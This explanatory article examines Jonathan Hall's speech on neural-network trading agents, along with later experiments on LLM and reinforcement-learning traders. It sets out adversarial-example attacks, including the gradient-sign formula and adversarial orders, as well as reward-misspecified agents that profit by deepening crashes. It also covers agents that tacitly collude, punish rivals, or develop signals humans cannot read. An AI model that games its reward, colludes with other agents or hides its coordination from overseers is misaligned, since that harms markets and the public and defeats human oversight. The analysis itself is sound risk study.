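# Jonathan Hall's "Monsters in the deep?" speech on AI trading agents and market stability

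## The speech and the ideas it starts from

Jonathan Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* is a speech about what could happen to financial markets if neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, chose and carried out trades. Hall gave it on 7 May 2024 at the University of Exeter Business School. He spoke as an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies and reduces risks to the UK financial system as a whole.

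Hall worked in trading before he joined the FPC in September 2020. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and, by his own account, had no financial experience when he got his first trading job in the mid-1990s. The Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall* page lists eight years at Credit Suisse Financial Products, ten at Goldman Sachs, where he became a partner in 2008, and time as a portfolio manager at Eisler Capital. He completed a doctorate in the philosophy of mind in 2024.

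The FPC grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when the government had to bail out banks and policymakers recognised that supervising banks one at a time was not enough. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, it normally has thirteen members: six Bank staff, five outsiders such as Hall, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which polices market conduct) and a non-voting Treasury representative. It can give the UK's financial regulators binding directions on certain matters, such as how much capital banks hold against losses, and can make recommendations more widely.

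Throughout the speech, Hall judges stability by whether a system absorbs an outside shock or amplifies it. He calls the forces of amplification the enemy of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), and mentions the autumn of 2022 as a time when the committee had to fight them. Prices of gilts (UK government bonds) fell sharply that September, which forced funds serving pension schemes to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down again. Each fund was responding sensibly to its own position, but together their responses amplified the shock, without any computer having to malfunction. The FPC recommended that the Bank of England step in, as Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) recount in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*.

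Hall said the views in the speech were his own and not necessarily those of the FPC, the Bank or the FCA. He called the analysis an extended thought experiment about systems that firms might build in future, and said he was not predicting that the risks would arise. He first asks whether a neural network could become what he calls a deep trading agent, one that selects trading strategies and executes them, and he thinks it could. He then asks how such agents would affect market stability, and sees two risks, either of which could amplify a shock. The first is that the agents might make markets more efficient in good times but leave them brittle and highly correlated, so that a surprise hits everyone in the same way. The second is that the agents' incentives might drift away from what regulators and the public want. A price can crash and recover without bringing down a bank, and Hall adds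 in a footnote that an unstable market is only a possible cause of an unstable financial system.

### Neural networks and two ways they go wrong

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or a run of recent prices. Each node in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a panda. Software sets the weights during training. It measures the error in the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

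A network with more than three layers usually counts as "deep". GPT-3, the language model Hall uses for scale, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Someone with access to such a model can read every parameter and still be unable to predict what the model will do next. Hall compares this with people. We can predict what a colleague will do without examining her neurons, because we know how she reacts to things. He calls this pattern of responses a reaction function, and much of what he later asks of trading firms is to learn the reaction functions of their machines.

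Two kinds of training matter for the argument. In supervised learning, the network is trained to match known right answers, so it ends up imitating some piece of the world. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The measure it is trained to maximise is called its reward function. A deep trading agent's final output would be an order sent straight to the market.

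Hall divides the possible problems into model failure, where the model does not do what its makers asked, and model misspecification, where it does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing. He illustrates each with a well-known example.

Hall illustrates model failure with a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a picture that an image classifier called GoogLeNet had labelled correctly and altered it by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked exactly the same to a person, but the network now labelled it a gibbon. Hall notes that the network was more confident in this label than it would have been for practically any real photograph of a gibbon.

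The alteration was far from random. For each pixel the researchers worked out whether a nudge up or a nudge down would increase the network's error, and then nudged every pixel the harmful way at once:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the picture, $\epsilon$ the size of the nudge and $J$ the error, measured for the picture $x$. Some invented numbers show why such a small nudge is enough. Suppose a model multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights averaging 0.01 in size and adds them up. A nudge of 0.007 to one pixel changes the total by about 0.00007. If the nudges to all 150,000 pixels move the total in the same direction, it changes by 10.5, which can easily change the picture's category. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the changes mostly cancel out.

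Hall applies this to trading by asking whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or malicious, could flip an agent's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Such an error would be harder to spot than the panda one, which is obvious to anyone who looks at the photograph. Nobody can tell from a series of prices whether a sudden "sell" is an error or a response to something real that humans have missed, so a supervisor would have little basis for deciding whether to switch the agent off.

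Malice has much better support than bad luck, Hall's other trigger. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, found that small, deliberately chosen orders badly damaged the accuracy of simple price-prediction models, while much larger random orders hardly affected it. Orders could form a harmful pattern by chance, but the same arithmetic that makes the panda attack work makes that unlikely.

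Hall mentions a partial remedy, which is to find the trick examples and train the model on them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that read handwritten digits, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence was 81.4% on the ones it still got wrong.

Hall illustrates model misspecification with the story of the paperclip maximiser. A factory owner acquires a super-intelligent system and has it programmed to maximise paperclip production. Output soars, but the system copies itself so that no one can switch it off, consumes the world's resources and eventually turns the owner into paperclips too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the example two decades earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change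 that goal. Hall concludes that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal", meaning that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

In a realistic trading example, a firm trains an agent to maximise profit. At first the agent profits by buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones, which also makes prices more accurate, so both the firm and the public benefit. Then it finds a strategy that earns more by pushing a falling price down further. Because the agent is judged only on profit, this counts as an improvement. Hall cites Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Here, profit stops being a good proxy for a stable, efficient market once the agent can earn more by destabilising it.

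The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. More and better training should help a model that misreads its inputs, but it will make a model with the wrong reward better at pursuing that reward.

### The market as an information processor

Hall then describes the market in the same terms as the network. The input is data about the world that bears, directly or indirectly, on the value of financial assets. Human and electronic traders process this data, and the output is prices at which people can actually trade. These prices let people transfer financial risk to one another and give everyone else information to act on, as when a company looks at bond prices before deciding whether to borrow. The world changes, partly in response to those prices, and the cycle begins again.

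The nodes in this machine are traders, and each is trying to earn a return rather than produce accurate prices. According to the efficient market hypothesis, their self-interest still leads to fair prices, which reflect all available information. Hall thinks this is only roughly true, for two reasons, each of which gives a kind of trader a way to make money.

Market prices don't fully reflect some information, so an asset's price can differ from its fair value. A value trader looks for these gaps and trades to profit from them. Market participants also act under constraints unrelated to value. A fund may have a loss limit that forces it to sell, or a mandate that forbids it to hold a certain asset. Such constraints can push a price away from fair value and keep it there for some time. A flow-analysis trader tries to predict the resulting trades and trade ahead of them.

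A value trader and a flow-analysis trader can take opposite positions in the same asset. Suppose a bond is worth 100 on all available information but trades at 95 because a fund has hit its loss limit and is selling. A careful observer can tell that the fund is only halfway through. The value trader buys at 95, expecting to make 5 when the price recovers. The flow-analysis trader expects the rest of the selling to push the price down to 90, so she borrows the bond, sells it at 95 and plans to buy it back at 90, also for a gain of 5.

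Both traders may turn out to be right, since the price can fall to 90 this month and return to 100 the next. In the meantime, the value trader's buying absorbs some of the fund's selling, while the flow-analysis trader's selling adds to it. Her later purchase will help the recovery, but by then the price has fallen further than the fund's selling alone would have pushed it. If the value trader has a loss limit of her own, set at 4, she also has to sell at 91, and the only participant who was absorbing the shock starts to amplify it.

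Hall concedes that real traders mix the two styles and that he separates them for illustration. The separation lets him imagine two agents, "Val", which trades on value, and "Flo", which trades on flows, and raise a different worry about each. It also shows why he describes the market as a machine made of nodes. If each node only has to turn information into trades for profit, it doesn't have to be a person.

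### What trading firms were doing at the time

In May 2024 Hall saw none of this in the market. Firms were cautious in their own interest, because an erratic algorithm is a problem for its owner's profits as well as for a regulator. He understood that some firms used deep learning to look for trading signals, then put those signals into older, more predictable algorithms. He thought this was less dangerous than letting the network trade.

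His main evidence was a survey by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports a 2022 investigation into firms that trade their own money at high speed. At the four firms studied, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for instruments such as shares and futures relied on machine learning, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. But the models were mostly linear and logistic regression, statistical methods far older than deep learning, and firms preferred them to neural networks. The models used hundreds or thousands of inputs, nearly all drawn from the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell), and took no account of economic fundamentals.

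The models also did less than Hall's agents would. A typical model predicted a price a moment ahead, and a rule written by a programmer then determined whether to send, amend or cancel an order. AFM found no firm using reinforcement learning, in which the model itself would choose the action, though most firms thought it promising. AFM was more concerned, and thought it likely that such an algorithm would learn to manipulate the market if that was profitable.

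AFM's survey supports Hall's statement that deep trading agents lay in the future, but AFM calls the findings a snapshot and says they do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The preference for regression also offers little reassurance about model failure. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the panda error on neural networks behaving like linear models, and showed that logistic regression has the same weakness. Their regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% when the images were doctored.

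Hall also announced a new survey by the Bank and the FCA, published that November. It covered the whole of UK finance, so it bears on trading only indirectly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of AI uses at 118 firms, and that 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

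These figures are for 2022 and 2024 and are now out of date. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade.

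## The value-trading agent and the risk of correlated markets

"Val" does the job of a brilliant human value trader who knows how an asset's price should respond to each piece of news. In Hall's account, its makers train it by supervised learning on past price changes and all the readable data relevant to fundamentals, until it can simulate the market.

A simulation only makes predictions, though. To trade, Val must also account for its own positions, profits and losses, so its makers add risk measures and stop-loss limits. They may then tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that chatbot makers use heavily. Val offers a human evaluator two options and she picks the better one. Over many rounds, her choices shift its reward function towards her preferences. Hall points out that firms use this method because they find it hard to specify what they want, and they end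 up with a reward function that nobody knows.

Suppose markets then stay calm for a long time. Val takes in more data than any person and reacts faster, so it earns better returns and investors move their money to it. Human traders in its area lose their funding and leave. Hall has seen this happen in high-speed trading. Early in his career, he set up several possible trades before a release such as the US payroll figures, then rushed to execute the one that fitted the news. He thinks no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

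Prices are now more accurate, but the market has lost the people who would have read the news differently and might have bought when Val was selling.

### Efficiency, resilience and 1998

Hall argues that efficiency can make a system less resilient, drawing on Robert Ulanowicz, an ecologist who measures an ecosystem's health by both qualities. If a predator in a lake gets all its energy from one species of fish, little energy is wasted, but the predator starves if a disease kills the fish. A lake with several less productive food chains wastes more energy but survives the disease. According to Hall, natural ecosystems cluster in a "window of viability" between too much efficiency and too little.

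This finding doesn't transfer directly to markets. Ecosystems far outside the window may have died out before anyone could measure them, and there is no comparable sample of dead and surviving markets. Hall doesn't say what the equivalent of a food chain would be, or how close to the edge markets are now. Unlike fish, traders can also, for example, hold back cash because they expect a crash. Still, spare capital and traders with unusual views look wasteful in good times but absorb the selling in bad times, and this more modest point doesn't depend on ecology.

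Hall considers the objection that machines might be good enough to make a market more efficient without making it less resilient. He doubts this because neural networks can be confidently wrong after a tiny change in their inputs, as in the panda example, and because of leverage, or trading with borrowed money.

As traders put more money into exploiting the same mispricing, each trade earns less. Ignoring interest, a fund that makes 2% on its positions can earn its investors 20% by holding positions worth ten times their money. If competition cuts the 2% to 0.5%, the fund needs positions worth forty times their money to earn the same return. At leverage $L$, a loss of $1/L$ on the positions wipes out the investors' money, so the fund would now fail after a 2.5% loss instead of a 10% loss.

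Hall compares this with the rise and fall of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. LTCM was very successful when he entered the markets in the mid-1990s, and banks and other funds were hiring mathematicians to make similar trades, which is probably how he got his first trading job. The thinking at the time was that if a trade lost money, you should double it. The Asian crisis followed in 1997 and the Russian crisis in 1998. LTCM's risk calculations didn't go back as far as the turbulence of 1987. The fund almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

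LTCM shows that clever people with similar models and a lot of borrowed money can endanger a market. It is weaker evidence that neural networks would make this more likely. Much of the damage came from the borrowing, and a Val that borrowed little could make the same mistake without needing a rescue.

### One agent failing and many agents agreeing

A single Val might behave erratically because of flawed training, or fail when the world changes in a way it can't adjust to. Either would hurt its owner, but in a varied market other traders would notice the mispriced asset and take the other side. The danger is larger if the other traders are also Vals, because they may not correct the mispricing.

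Suppose each of $N$ agents sends orders whose size varies with standard deviation $s$, and the orders of any two agents have correlation $r$. The variance of the average order is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)r\right)$$

With 100 independent agents, $r$ is 0 and the standard deviation of the average is 0.10$s$, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. If $r$ rises to 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71$s$. The 100 agents now move the market about as much as two independent ones would if each traded fifty times as much. Even with 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is still about 0.71$s$. Because $s$ hasn't changed, a regulator who inspected the agents one at a time would see no increase in risk.

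The case against Val therefore depends heavily on whether $r$ would rise. Hall concedes that it might not, because Val and its "cousins" could be as diverse as human traders if their makers used different data, set the models up differently and trained them for different time horizons. He even thinks it quite possible that AI will increase diversity at first.

Hall suspects that diversity would fall later. Firms would agree on the best design, and models would eventually take in all the readable data, so they would no longer differ in what they had read. They would also trade over several time horizons at once. Investors would then have no reason to fund an alternative. Human traders differ partly because none of them can know everything, and Hall thinks this limitation makes the market safer.

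The claim about funding is the easiest to dispute. If a hundred identical agents misprice an asset, anyone with a different agent can profit from their mistake. But that profit may come only when the identical agents turn out to be wrong, and during a long calm spell the different agent may earn less than they do and lose its investors first. Hall also notes that AI produces huge amounts of new data, which makes it less certain that every model will be trained on all the available data.

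### Experiments with language-model traders

Researchers have put large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind chatbots, into simulated markets, though they have not tested a market full of Vals. Some results support the idea that such agents would make prices more accurate.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) set up markets with 20 copies of the same model. The asset paid an average of 0.7 per period while cash earned 5%, which made the asset worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. Human groups produced large bubbles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, with average squared errors of 0.54 and 0.79, compared with about 430 for the average human price. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, but much smaller than the human ones. Henning and colleagues also found that strategies varied less among the LLMs than among people, which fits Hall's worry. But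 the instructions contained everything needed to calculate the asset's value, and valuing a real company is much harder.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), eight GPT-4o traders corrected a price that was too low but not one that was too high. The asset was worth $28. When its price started at $14, it climbed towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Two of the traders had instructions to be optimistic and none could sell borrowed shares, so the set-up may have caused some of this difference. The traders also followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. Lopez-Lira warns that many agents with similar models and prompts could therefore respond alike without any coordination.

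Traders can herd by copying each other or by reacting in the same way to the same news. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for copying by repeating an earlier experiment with four LLMs, all released by early 2025. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could also see earlier trades. Traders counted as herding if they ignored their own signal and followed the majority.

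In one version of the game, herding could be profitable because prices adjusted slowly to the information in earlier trades. The LLMs never herded, and they followed their own signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The difference in herding itself was small, because the professionals herded in only about 6% of decisions, according to a breakdown in the slides for *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026).

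The LLMs' independence came partly from a mistake. In one round the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 96 or 83, and buying would have been right either way.

When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. No real firm could give its agents such perfect advice, but firms would have a reason to train their agents to earn the extra profit.

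Even the reassuring result has limited relevance to Val. In that version of the game, three of the four models followed their private signals in every decision. This makes traders look independent when their signals differ, but if they had all received the same signal, they would all have placed the same kind of order.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly models trade when they see the same information. They gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and fair value could explain, and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. About half of a single model's variance would remain however many models were averaged, which implies an $r$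 of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

The evidence suggests a link with capability but doesn't establish one, because seven models make only 21 pairs and the pairs share models. Not everything in the remainder is an error, since two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend also count as correlated.

Ross and colleagues then ran a market in which the asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed fair value more closely. The LLMs' agreement helped here, since agents that all buy an underpriced asset correct its price quickly.

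Next, every LLM received eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high. With only LLMs in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The share of LLM orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hall's picture of a market that is efficient in good times and brittle when something goes wrong. It was also an extreme test, because the comments unanimously told the agents to trade on the lower value and there were no well-informed sceptics to take the other side. Each market contained only one kind of LLM, so the experiment did not test how much damage the weaker correlation between different models would do.

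All these traders are also LLMs, which learn mainly from text and then follow a prompt, while Val would learn from prices and fundamentals. Different Vals might still agree, because there is only one history of market prices to train on, but the LLM experiments can't show how strongly they would agree. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of such agents would affect a market.

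### Remedies for a single agent

Hall calls the news on remedies "mixed". To make Val more predictable, he recommends extensive training, possibly including inputs designed to fool it and practice in simulated markets. Such training can fix weaknesses that testers find, but it is less useful against a crisis that nobody thought to simulate.

Managers can also try to interpret the model, often with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input changes the result when added to different combinations of the others. A manager might learn that Val sold a bond mainly because of inflation data. But two subtly different models can have the same simple explanation, and one model can have several. Two models with the same explanation might trade alike for years and then diverge in a crisis. Hall concludes that a manager who chooses a complex model over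 a simple one is responsible for whatever the difference causes. This gives managers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them foresee the difference.

Hall's less dangerous option, using deep learning only to find signals, makes each firm's orders easier to predict. But it doesn't make firms different from one another, and simple rules can also do harm. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell (Kohli, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, 2026).

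Making Val adaptable is harder. Its makers could keep training it on new data, but a neural network can then overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After a calm decade, Val might have lost what it learned about crashes. Instead of retraining Val, its makers could supply new information in a prompt, but Hall warns that this can also make a model adjust too aggressively.

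A model can also adjust too little. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual convention by making red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 then got every decision backwards, even though the instructions explained the colours. The more advanced Claude 3.7 handled the change, so this weakness may fade as models improve.

Since no remedy fully solves either problem, Hall wants every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch.

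### When many agents share a stop limit

A stop limit that triggers selling protects one firm by passing its risk to someone else. If many firms have similar limits, one firm's sales can trigger another's, in a spiral like the one in the gilt market in 2022. Hall recognises this danger and points to flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes. In the best-known case, in 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. He worries that self-reinforcing selling among high-frequency traders could spread to algorithms with much larger positions. Still, he recommends stop limits without explaining how to prevent them from all triggering at once.

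Wang and Saxena simulated this problem. They measured how often real LLMs bought or sold in various conditions, then created hundreds of simple agents that traded with the same probabilities. A sell-off that would have lowered the price by 9.2% on its own lowered it by 17.3% when 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model were present. Agents based on an OpenAI model that didn't react to falling prices added nothing to the fall.

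The depth of the price falls depended heavily on the design of the loss limit. When agents sold automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. When agents with a 3% loss had to stop trading but kept their shares, the same sell-off lowered the price by at most 9.2%. The collapses are probably more severe than a large real market would suffer, because every agent had the same limit and the simulated market was only about as liquid as the market for a thinly traded stock.

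Kohli found a similar effect in a simulation of AI wealth managers, which automatically reduced their clients' holdings when volatility or losses passed a threshold. Spreading clients across more AI providers changed the worst market-wide selling by only 0.2%. Combining varied thresholds, sales spread over several days and limits on how much the agents could trade at once reduced it by 63%. Kohli's explanation is that differences of opinion mostly move money from one share to another, while a common rule for cutting risk makes agents sell across all their holdings.

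If that is right, Hall worried too much about similar models and too little about similar risk rules. But the result depends on what the agents' opinions are about. When Kohli gave all the agents the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2% no matter how many providers there were.

Kohli also replayed share prices from the LTCM crisis, with AI-managed accounts holding 10% of the market. The accounts deepened the 25.3% fall by about 2.5 percentage points, or by about 0.7 points with the three safeguards in place.

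Stopping an agent without selling its assets is easy in these simulations because the investors have no loans to repay. A fund with leverage of 25 loses all its equity if its assets fall 4%, and its lenders may demand cash well before that. A kill switch can stop the fund's agent from trading, but the fund may still have to sell assets to raise that cash. By the time Hall's Val dominates the market, competition has pushed its owners into borrowing this heavily.

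## The flow-trading agent and the risk of collusion and amplified shocks

"Flo" trades on what it expects other participants to do next. Hall models it on a human trader who studies other people's psychology and constraints and thinks that anyone who looks only at fair value is hopelessly naive. Such a trader might work out, for example, how a trend-following fund will change its positions if volatility rises. High-frequency algorithms already do a simple version of this. Some study the order book, and some send small orders to see who responds. Others, when they find that they have sold to a large institution that is still buying, quickly buy the shares back and then buy more.

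Flo would use reinforcement learning in a market where other agents are also learning, whereas Val learns from a fixed record of past prices. Flo's rivals adapt to what it does, so a strategy that worked last month may stop working, and a trade that loses money today may prove profitable by changing how they trade tomorrow.

Hall has three worries about Flo, the flow-trading agent. Flo and its rivals might collude tacitly, keeping profits above the competitive level without any agreement or instruction. They might develop signals that humans can't read, or influence one another's learning. And Flo might make a market shock worse because turmoil is profitable. Most experiments so far are about tacit collusion.

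### Why holding back can pay

Suppose two agents trade the same asset round after round. If both hold back, each earns 10 a round. If one trades aggressively while the other holds back, it earns 15 in that round, but the other then responds in kind and each earns 4 a round from then on. Let $d$ be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one. Holding back is at least as good as defecting if

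$$\frac{10}{1-d} \ge 15 + \frac{4d}{1-d}$$

which simplifies to $d \ge 5/11$, or about 0.45. At a weight of 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and defecting is worth 91.

In a footnote, Hall says cooperation is the better strategy unless the "discount factor" is very high. This is correct for the discount rate $r$, but economists normally use "discount factor" for $d = 1/(1+r)$, and a high $d$ makes cooperation easier. Cooperation in this example fails if $r$ is above 120% a round. Agents that meet many times a day would have a rate per round close to zero, so impatience is unlikely to stop them from cooperating.

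The calculation shows that cooperation can last, but not that agents will learn to cooperate. If holding back alone earns less than 4, two agents that always trade aggressively are also in a stable position, because neither can gain by changing alone. Hall therefore overstates the risk when he says that Flo and its cousins would "naturally" collude. The example also assumes that each agent can see what the other did. In a real market, an agent sees a price that many other traders' orders also affect, so it may miss a defection or punish a rival that did not defect.

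### Learning to collude in a simulated market

Hall relied on a 2024 version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a study by three finance professors. The latest version is Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). In their simulated market, a new asset trades in each period, much like an option that is about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what it is worth. Noise traders place random orders, and investors who ignore news buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price, weighing its accuracy against the cost of holding a large position.

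When the speculators buy an underpriced asset, they push its price up and reduce each other's profit. If each order moves the price by a fixed amount per unit, two speculators acting as a cartel would trade a quarter less than two competing ones, and each would earn 12.5% more.

The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value, $Q$, for every order it could place in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

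$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,(\text{profit} + 0.95\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

Here $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest value in the table for the next situation, and 0.95 is the value of $d$. The agent often places random orders at first, then increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate. It has no information about who its rivals are or how they trade.

When there was little noise, the agents closed about three-quarters of the gap between competitive and cartel profits, and earned about 10% more than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues tested the trained agents by adding an unexpected order to the noise traders' flow. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade did not change what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led them to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and less strongly in the one after. This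 is a price-trigger strategy, in which the agents limit their trading until the price moves too far, then punish each other, even if a random order caused the move.

When there was a lot of noise, the agents could infer too little about their rivals from the price for this to work, but profits were still above the competitive level because of a flaw in how the agents learned. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as an agent that has placed a large buy order, the price jumps and the agent makes a big loss. It then lowers its estimate of that order's profit and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the agent gets lucky instead, it keeps placing the order until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the agents all become too cautious, which raises profits for all of them. Dou and colleagues call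 this "over-pruning" and nickname it "artificial stupidity". Profits were lowest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither mechanism worked well.

Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, because the best-informed traders put less of what they knew into their orders.

Hall's summary of the 2024 version mentions only noise as a factor in whether price-trigger strategies work. In the 2025 version, they also depend on having many investors who ignore news. Without these investors, the market maker concentrates on accurate pricing, and speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. Prices then contain too little information for the agents to monitor each other, even when there is hardly any noise. The explanation for the other mechanism has changed too. In slides for an early version, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) attributed it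 to biased learning combined with a "hub-spoke conspiracy", a term for rivals who coordinate through a shared intermediary. The 2025 version attributes it to over-pruning alone.

### Collusion or bad learning

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. By their definition, agents collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. For a committee concerned with market stability, the effect of this behaviour on the market matters more than whether it is called collusion.

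A more serious objection is that the high-noise agents may just be bad at trading. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to trade aggressively for one period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had closed 86% of the gap between competition and the cartel, but the rival didn't react. The forced trade raised the deviating agent's profit by 23% of what it would earn in a competitive period. Agents trained only on current-period profit, which later punishment can't affect, traded even more cautiously. This bias towards caution disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

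A firm that made this correction could trade more and take profits from its rivals, so the high-noise result should be hard to sustain among competing firms with good engineers. It would last longer if all the firms made the same mistake, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may share their errors. Dou and colleagues accept that the high-noise case may not count as collusion under a stricter definition, but point out that it harms the market in much the same way.

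Tran and Yu's experiment doesn't refute the low-noise result, because their market has no investors who ignore news. In Dou and colleagues' theory, traders can't sustain price-trigger strategies without such investors.

### More capable agents and more realistic markets

A table of values is very different from the deep neural network Hall has in mind. Two papers by Koulouris and Campajola use such networks in a different setting, where two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Selling lowers the price for both, so competing agents rush to sell first, while cooperating agents would spread their sales evenly.

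In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), agents that saw only the current situation stayed close to the competitive result, while agents that could also see recent prices and their own past trades beat it much more often.

The later paper, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), looked for punishment in ten pairs of trained agents, all of which got better prices than competing agents would. The researchers forced one agent to start with a trade that would have been profitable if its rival had ignored it. The rival sold faster over the next four steps, and in all 10,000 test cases this cost the first agent more than it gained. Other selling schedules would have earned the rival more and hurt the first agent less, so the response looks more like punishment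 than ordinary self-interest.

This is good evidence that neural networks can learn to enforce tacit collusion, but the simulated price had almost no random movement. The rival's adjustments were around a tenth of a unit or less at most steps. Selling an extra tenth of a unit permanently lowers a price of 10 by only 0.0001, a change that ordinary trading would easily hide.

Firms can train their agents in simulated markets much faster than in real time, so training time is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one period per second. Koulouris and Campajola's networks needed only 40,000 rounds of ten steps.

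The rivals an agent trains against may matter more. Koulouris and Campajola's agents learned alongside the rival they later faced, but competing firms would train theirs separately, each against its own guess at what the others will do. In Tran and Yu's game, where two firms set prices, a small LLM trained against copies of itself learned a fixed pricing rule and ignored its rival. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but did not learn to punish price cuts. When it trained against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this last agent could keep prices high and make a 10% cut unprofitable, but only in four of nine training runs. In the trading market, none of the LLMs punished a rival unless the prompt told them to.

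Dou and colleagues report that their results hold for a wide range of learning speeds and exploration rates. They also find that collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows. Their main experiments use just two speculators, a setup that fits a specialised market better than a large stock exchange.

### Signals and opponent shaping

Agents can collude tacitly without exchanging messages, because each one only has to react to prices. Hall thinks this may be part of a broader problem of emergent communication, in which agents develop signals that humans can't interpret. For instance, a pattern of small orders could come to mean "hold back" without anyone having programmed it.

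None of these trading experiments found such a code, although Tran and Yu gave some LLM traders an open channel, with one message per period. In 79–84% of cases the traders proposed acting together, but they never threatened each other and didn't respond when one of them deviated. Agents trained for longer with such a channel might behave differently.

In opponent shaping, an agent influences how its rival learns. An ordinary learner chooses the action that earns the most reward given how its rival behaves now. An opponent-shaping learner also estimates how its action will change the rival's next update. Tran and Yu note that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners end up defecting, while opponent-shaping learners cooperate as long as the other side does.

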